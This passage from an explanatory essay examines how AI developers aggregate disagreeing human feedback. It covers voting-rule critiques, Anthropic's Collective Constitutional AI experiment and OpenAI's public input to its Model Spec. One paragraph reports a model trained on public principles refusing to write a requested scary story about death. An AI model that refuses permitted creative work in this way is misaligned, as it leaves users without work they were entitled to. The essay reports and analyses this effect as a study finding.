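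These results are strong, and they favour majorities. The 45 raters who ranked A last would get A every time. Even with the lottery, that chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant, since a large majority of its users prefer to read about something else. When probability is divided among several answers, the chatbot reflects the disagreement only over many conversations, and someone who asks once may get an answer that most people liked less than another.

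### Who should pick the rule?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose the rule deliberately, with help from voting theory. In one of their designs, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and the developers combine the rankings by a stated rule before fitting a reward model. In another, the developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer. They then apply it to a representative sample of everyone with a stake in the system and combine the predicted ratings by a rule anyone can inspect.

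They expect this to be fairer, to catch more mistakes and to win wider acceptance. Theory can also identify practical weaknesses. Suppose three raters' honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first rater can pull the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting 0. The median stays at 6, so a developer who worries about exaggeration has a reason to use the median.

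Baum and Slavkovik argue that collective procedures move moral decisions elsewhere, and they name this paper as a target. They accept that some properties voting theorists recommend, such as resistance to near-copies, are fairly uncontroversial, but they regard others as moral positions. One is treating all raters alike, when a patient might reasonably want a doctor's judgement to count for more than a stranger's. Some questions perhaps should not go to a vote at all. Baum and Slavkovik argue that if someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it, combining the views of many other users would violate that person's autonomy.

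Conitzer and colleagues reasonably reply that developers cannot avoid aggregation by ignoring it. Anyone who fits one reward model to people who disagree is already using a voting rule, probably the Borda count or Copeland's rule. That choice of rule was a hidden moral decision before voting theorists identified it. Conitzer and colleagues also don't claim that theory can settle the decision. They ask who should give feedback and whether some raters should count for more, and leave both questions open.

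Baum and Slavkovik can answer that identifying a decision does not settle it. A developer can learn from the theorems that B wins by breadth of support and A by majority, and that whether C should matter depends on which property the developer wants. Which property to want is a question of moral philosophy, and a longer list of properties won't answer it. A company might also present a theorem about its voting rule as if it justified the result.

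Baum and Slavkovik are closer to Conitzer and colleagues than their criticism suggests. They accept collective methods but ask for assumptions that people can see, challenge and revise. An explicit rule of the kind Conitzer and colleagues propose would be a good start. At present, most of the 100 raters would have no way of knowing that there had been a vote. If a company published its rule, its pool of answers and its treatment of split judgements, the 55 who preferred A could at least find out why the chatbot says B. They could then argue that a majority should prevail, and the other 45 could argue for compromise.

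## Public input to the rules of Claude and ChatGPT

Some AI companies publish rules for their chatbots, though these are written principles rather than voting rules. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules for ChatGPT the Model Spec. Each company has asked about 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

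In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public consultations on AI. The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. In this method, a language model does part of the human raters' job by comparing two answers and choosing the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Changing the principles can therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

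*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults supplied the principles through Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers also had to make many decisions themselves.

| Stage | Decision | Reason given |
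|---|---|---|
| Before | Sample only US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography | Several of the team lived in the US and knew it well |
| Before | Admit only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it | Pilots without this filter attracted spam |
| Before | Write 21 "seed" statements as examples | Without them, people in pilots made unsuitable proposals |
| Before | Require 30 votes before anyone could add a statement | Fewer duplicates and less nonsense |
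| During | Remove or rewrite statements, leaving 275 | Duplication, nonsense, abuse, irrelevance or bad phrasing |
| After | Score statements by agreement across opinion groups | Protection against the "tyranny of the majority" |
| After | Keep the top statements, up to 95 distinct ideas | Anthropic's own constitution had 95 |
| After | Merge similar statements | Repeated ideas would get extra weight |
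| After | Reword statements as instructions | The training method needs that form |
| After | Give principles equal weight and no rule for conflicts | None |
| After | Train and test both models in the same way | To isolate the effect of the constitution |

The filter excluded much of the public. Huang and colleagues assumed it would cause little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and having heard of ChatGPT was not enough to qualify. People who never read about AI may still have to live with its effects, so their claim to be counted is not obviously weaker.

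Huang and colleagues also doubt that the seed statements made much difference, since people had 275 statements to vote on by the end. But at least nine of the 21 seeds survive in the public constitution, some of them merged with other statements. One came from Anthropic's constitution, and the principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" now appears word for word in both documents. Participants could have voted the seeds down, so their survival is evidence that people agreed with them, but weaker evidence of what people would have asked for unprompted.

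Moderation involved judgement too. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot couldn't report anything. Moderators couldn't remove it for that reason if the AI were an agent that can send email.

### Agreement across groups

The Polis software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a score for group-aware consensus (GAC):

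GAC(s) = P(agree | first group) × P(agree | second group)

Like Nash's bargaining solution, the rule multiplies one number for each side, so strong support in one group can't easily make up for weak support in the other. Each number is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement.

Suppose the first group has 800 people and the second has 200. Statement X has the support of 95% of the first group and 75% of the second, or 91% of everybody. Statement Y has the support of 85% and 87%, or about 85% of everybody. Multiplying the two groups' support gives Y 0.74 and X 0.71, so Y ranks higher despite having less support overall. The rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, and the result also depends on how the software divides the majority. If it had split the 800 into two groups with the same levels of support, their view would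 have counted twice and X would have led by 0.68 to 0.63.

Huang and colleagues kept enough statements to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so if Anthropic had written a shorter constitution, the public's would have been shorter too. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, which admits Y and excludes X in the example. They wanted a document similar enough for their training method to work unchanged, and they accept that there was no "true" threshold.

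Of the statements that failed, one put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements, and neither had enough support across the two groups. The public constitution therefore favours both responses that respect human autonomy and responses that encourage the common good, without explaining what to do when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Selecting for consensus tends to remove the questions on which people disagree, which are the ones that most need a decision procedure.

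### Two constitutions, two models

The two constitutions share about half their concepts. The public one has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. The public one puts more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often encourages good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule against appearing to have medical authority.

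The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. For harmlessness, the company's version led by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, so raters would choose its answer about 53% of the time. (The results table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, so not much can rest on it.)

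The public model also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted it to decline. But a model trained on the public's rules may therefore match the public's political opinions less closely than a model trained on a company's rules.

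Some principles had effects that participants may not have expected. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the company's model wrote one and the public model refused. Huang and colleagues link the refusal to the public principle "Choose the response that is least scary". People who agreed that an AI should not be scary were probably not thinking about readers who enjoy horror. The researchers acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour to help them see what a principle would do in practice.

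### OpenAI asks about examples

In the exercise described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants saw requests that a user might make, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. Disagreement between the participants and the model suggested that the Spec might need changing.

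| Stage | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Recruit about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English | A wide spread of views for a first test |
| Before | Choose prompts where the ideal answer may be subjective | To compare people's reasoning with the Spec's principles |
| Before | Have AI models generate the answers | To cover different realistic opinions |
| Before | Supply criteria for participants to rate, besides any they wrote | To learn why people preferred an answer |
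| During | Show each person 5 to 20 prompts instead of the Spec | To get detailed reasoning about specific cases |
| After | Have GPT-5 Thinking apply the Spec | To compare people's choices with the written rules |
| After | Concentrate on shared preferences and the largest gaps | Disagreement among participants could wait for later research |
| After | Have a researcher or a model turn the gaps into proposals | Researchers catch nuances, while models can handle more data |
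| After | Adopt, defer or decline each proposal | Principle, safety, feasibility and changes already planned |
| After | Finish without asking participants about the final proposals | None, though OpenAI lists this as a limitation |

People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concludes that people largely agree with the Spec.

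The 80% agreement is less informative than it sounds, mostly for reasons OpenAI itself gives. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, so another model might have ranked the answers differently. GPT-5 Thinking was also trained on data about human preferences, so part of the agreement may come from what it learned about people's preferences in general. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec. If the model still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the original figure would be little evidence about the Spec.

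A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the participants' criteria to score answers. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The researchers multiplied a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it counts for 4 × 2, or 8. A criterion that only its author saw and rated 10 counts for 10, so one enthusiast can outweigh 16 people who mildly agree. Adding up the ratings would instead have given the 16 people's criterion 64 and the single author's 10.

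Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each prompt by keeping up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. They warn that this list often reflects the dominant views among participants. They acknowledge that other ways of combining the ratings would give different scores, and they released the data so that others could try them. In a test with new pairs of answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time.

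### What OpenAI adopted and declined

The news site LLMBase summarises the outcome in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but it declined because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more research and product work.

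The refusal on political targeting is easier to defend. A single tailored message may do little harm, but millions might affect an election. Participants were judging one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to think about the combined effect.

The dispute over erotica was mainly about timing. In October 2025, seven weeks after publishing the results, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The survey did not require OpenAI to make the change in August, and critics had no power to stop it in October.

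OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest rules, which users can't override.

### Who decides in late 2026

Anthropic's current text is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. They also credit colleagues, people outside the company and several Claude models. In its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic says that publishing the document allows people to give useful feedback.

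Anthropic expects to revise the constitution as its understanding improves. As a safeguard, *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* proposes that Anthropic always consult at least Askell, the constitution's main author, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and say publicly if it overrides either. The public would learn about these disagreements but would not be guaranteed a hearing.

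Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, and it describes collective alignment as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values and invited comments on them. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. Developers can direct the model within those limits, and users within whatever the developers allow. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Spec remains the only source of "root-level" instructions, which rank above all others.

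Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the public a binding say in its rules. People can read the rules, comment on them and answer surveys, but each company decides what to do with the responses.

### Should the public's answer be binding?

OpenAI makes the main case for company discretion. Its reviewers could consider whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation, or whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. Participants gave their views on erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. A company also has to obey the law, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Public deliberation can also be slow. British Columbia's assembly spent most of a year on one question, while OpenAI usually writes the Spec for models up to three months ahead. Finally, 1,000 people who can read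 English are a small and selective sample of the world's population.

These are good reasons to review a survey before acting on it, but weaker reasons for the company to be the only reviewer. An independent panel would also have to follow the law, and it could hear from experts on mass manipulation. A small sample is a reason to survey more people. The company's reputation matters mainly to the company, so it gives someone who loses by a rule little reason to accept it.

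The case for giving the public more power also has support inside the industry. In 2023 Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* said that a few developers mostly set AI values, with little chance for the public to weigh in. Huang and colleagues point to a growing consensus that developers should not be the sole deciders, and CIP calls public input into model behaviour crucial. OpenAI says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. None of these statements is a call for a binding vote, but if no single institution should define ideal behaviour, it is hard to see why one should always have the final say over the defaults. Baum and Slavkovik's demand for assumptions that people can challenge and revise also supports giving the public more than a chance to comment, since a company can ignore comments.

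A company could make a limited promise in advance, as British Columbia's government did with its referendum. OpenAI, for example, could keep rules about catastrophic risks out of a public process but agree to follow the result on how ChatGPT discusses conspiracy theories. It would still choose which questions to put to the public, but it would commit to accepting the answers before seeing them.

Some questions need no collective answer. In October 2026 OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules because it thought replies should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. This resembles Yudkowsky's approach to pizza toppings. Adapting to each user works less well for political persuasion, which affects people outside the conversation.

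### Changing the result by changing the public

People would also have more reason to manipulate a binding process. Seth Baum argues in a 2024 paper that people can bias an AI that follows society's values by changing who is counted, how their views are read or what they think. All three are possible in exercises like these, even if nobody at either company intended to manipulate the result.

Whose views were counted depended on Anthropic's filter and on OpenAI's requirement that participants read English. A sponsor who knew how opinions differed between groups could choose a filter that favoured its own side and still report a balanced sample. How those views were interpreted depended on how participants were divided into opinion groups and on the model that interpreted the Spec. In the example above, splitting one group put X ahead of Y. Both companies released data from their exercises,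 so outsiders can recount the answers under other rules, but they can't recover the opinions of people who were never invited.

Changing what people think is harder to detect. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people may influence the opinions it later collects, and so may a government or a campaign. If a chatbot had presented one side of an issue as common sense for years, the results would reflect some of that influence even with a perfect sample and a fair count. An independent organiser could stop the company from using the first two kinds of manipulation, but not this one. Leaving the decision with the company doesn't remove the problem either, since its staff live in the same society and have interests of their own.

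### Do participants find it legitimate?

There is little direct evidence about whether participants thought these processes had authority. Huang and colleagues gave participants a feedback form and received no reports of negative experiences, which is reassuring only about how people were treated. In OpenAI's case, 685 of the original participants, roughly two-thirds, came back for the follow-up study, but they may have had many reasons for returning.

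OpenAI worries that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find those parts hard to interpret. People may also have mixed reactions, like the volunteer who thought the food charity's algorithm was fair but came to trust the charity less.

Participants' expectations probably matter too. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that the company invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Someone who accepted might have expected more influence than a research experiment could offer. A company could investigate this by telling participants which of their proposals it had adopted or declined, and why, then asking whether they accepted the outcome. The most useful answers would come from people who had wanted something the company refused.
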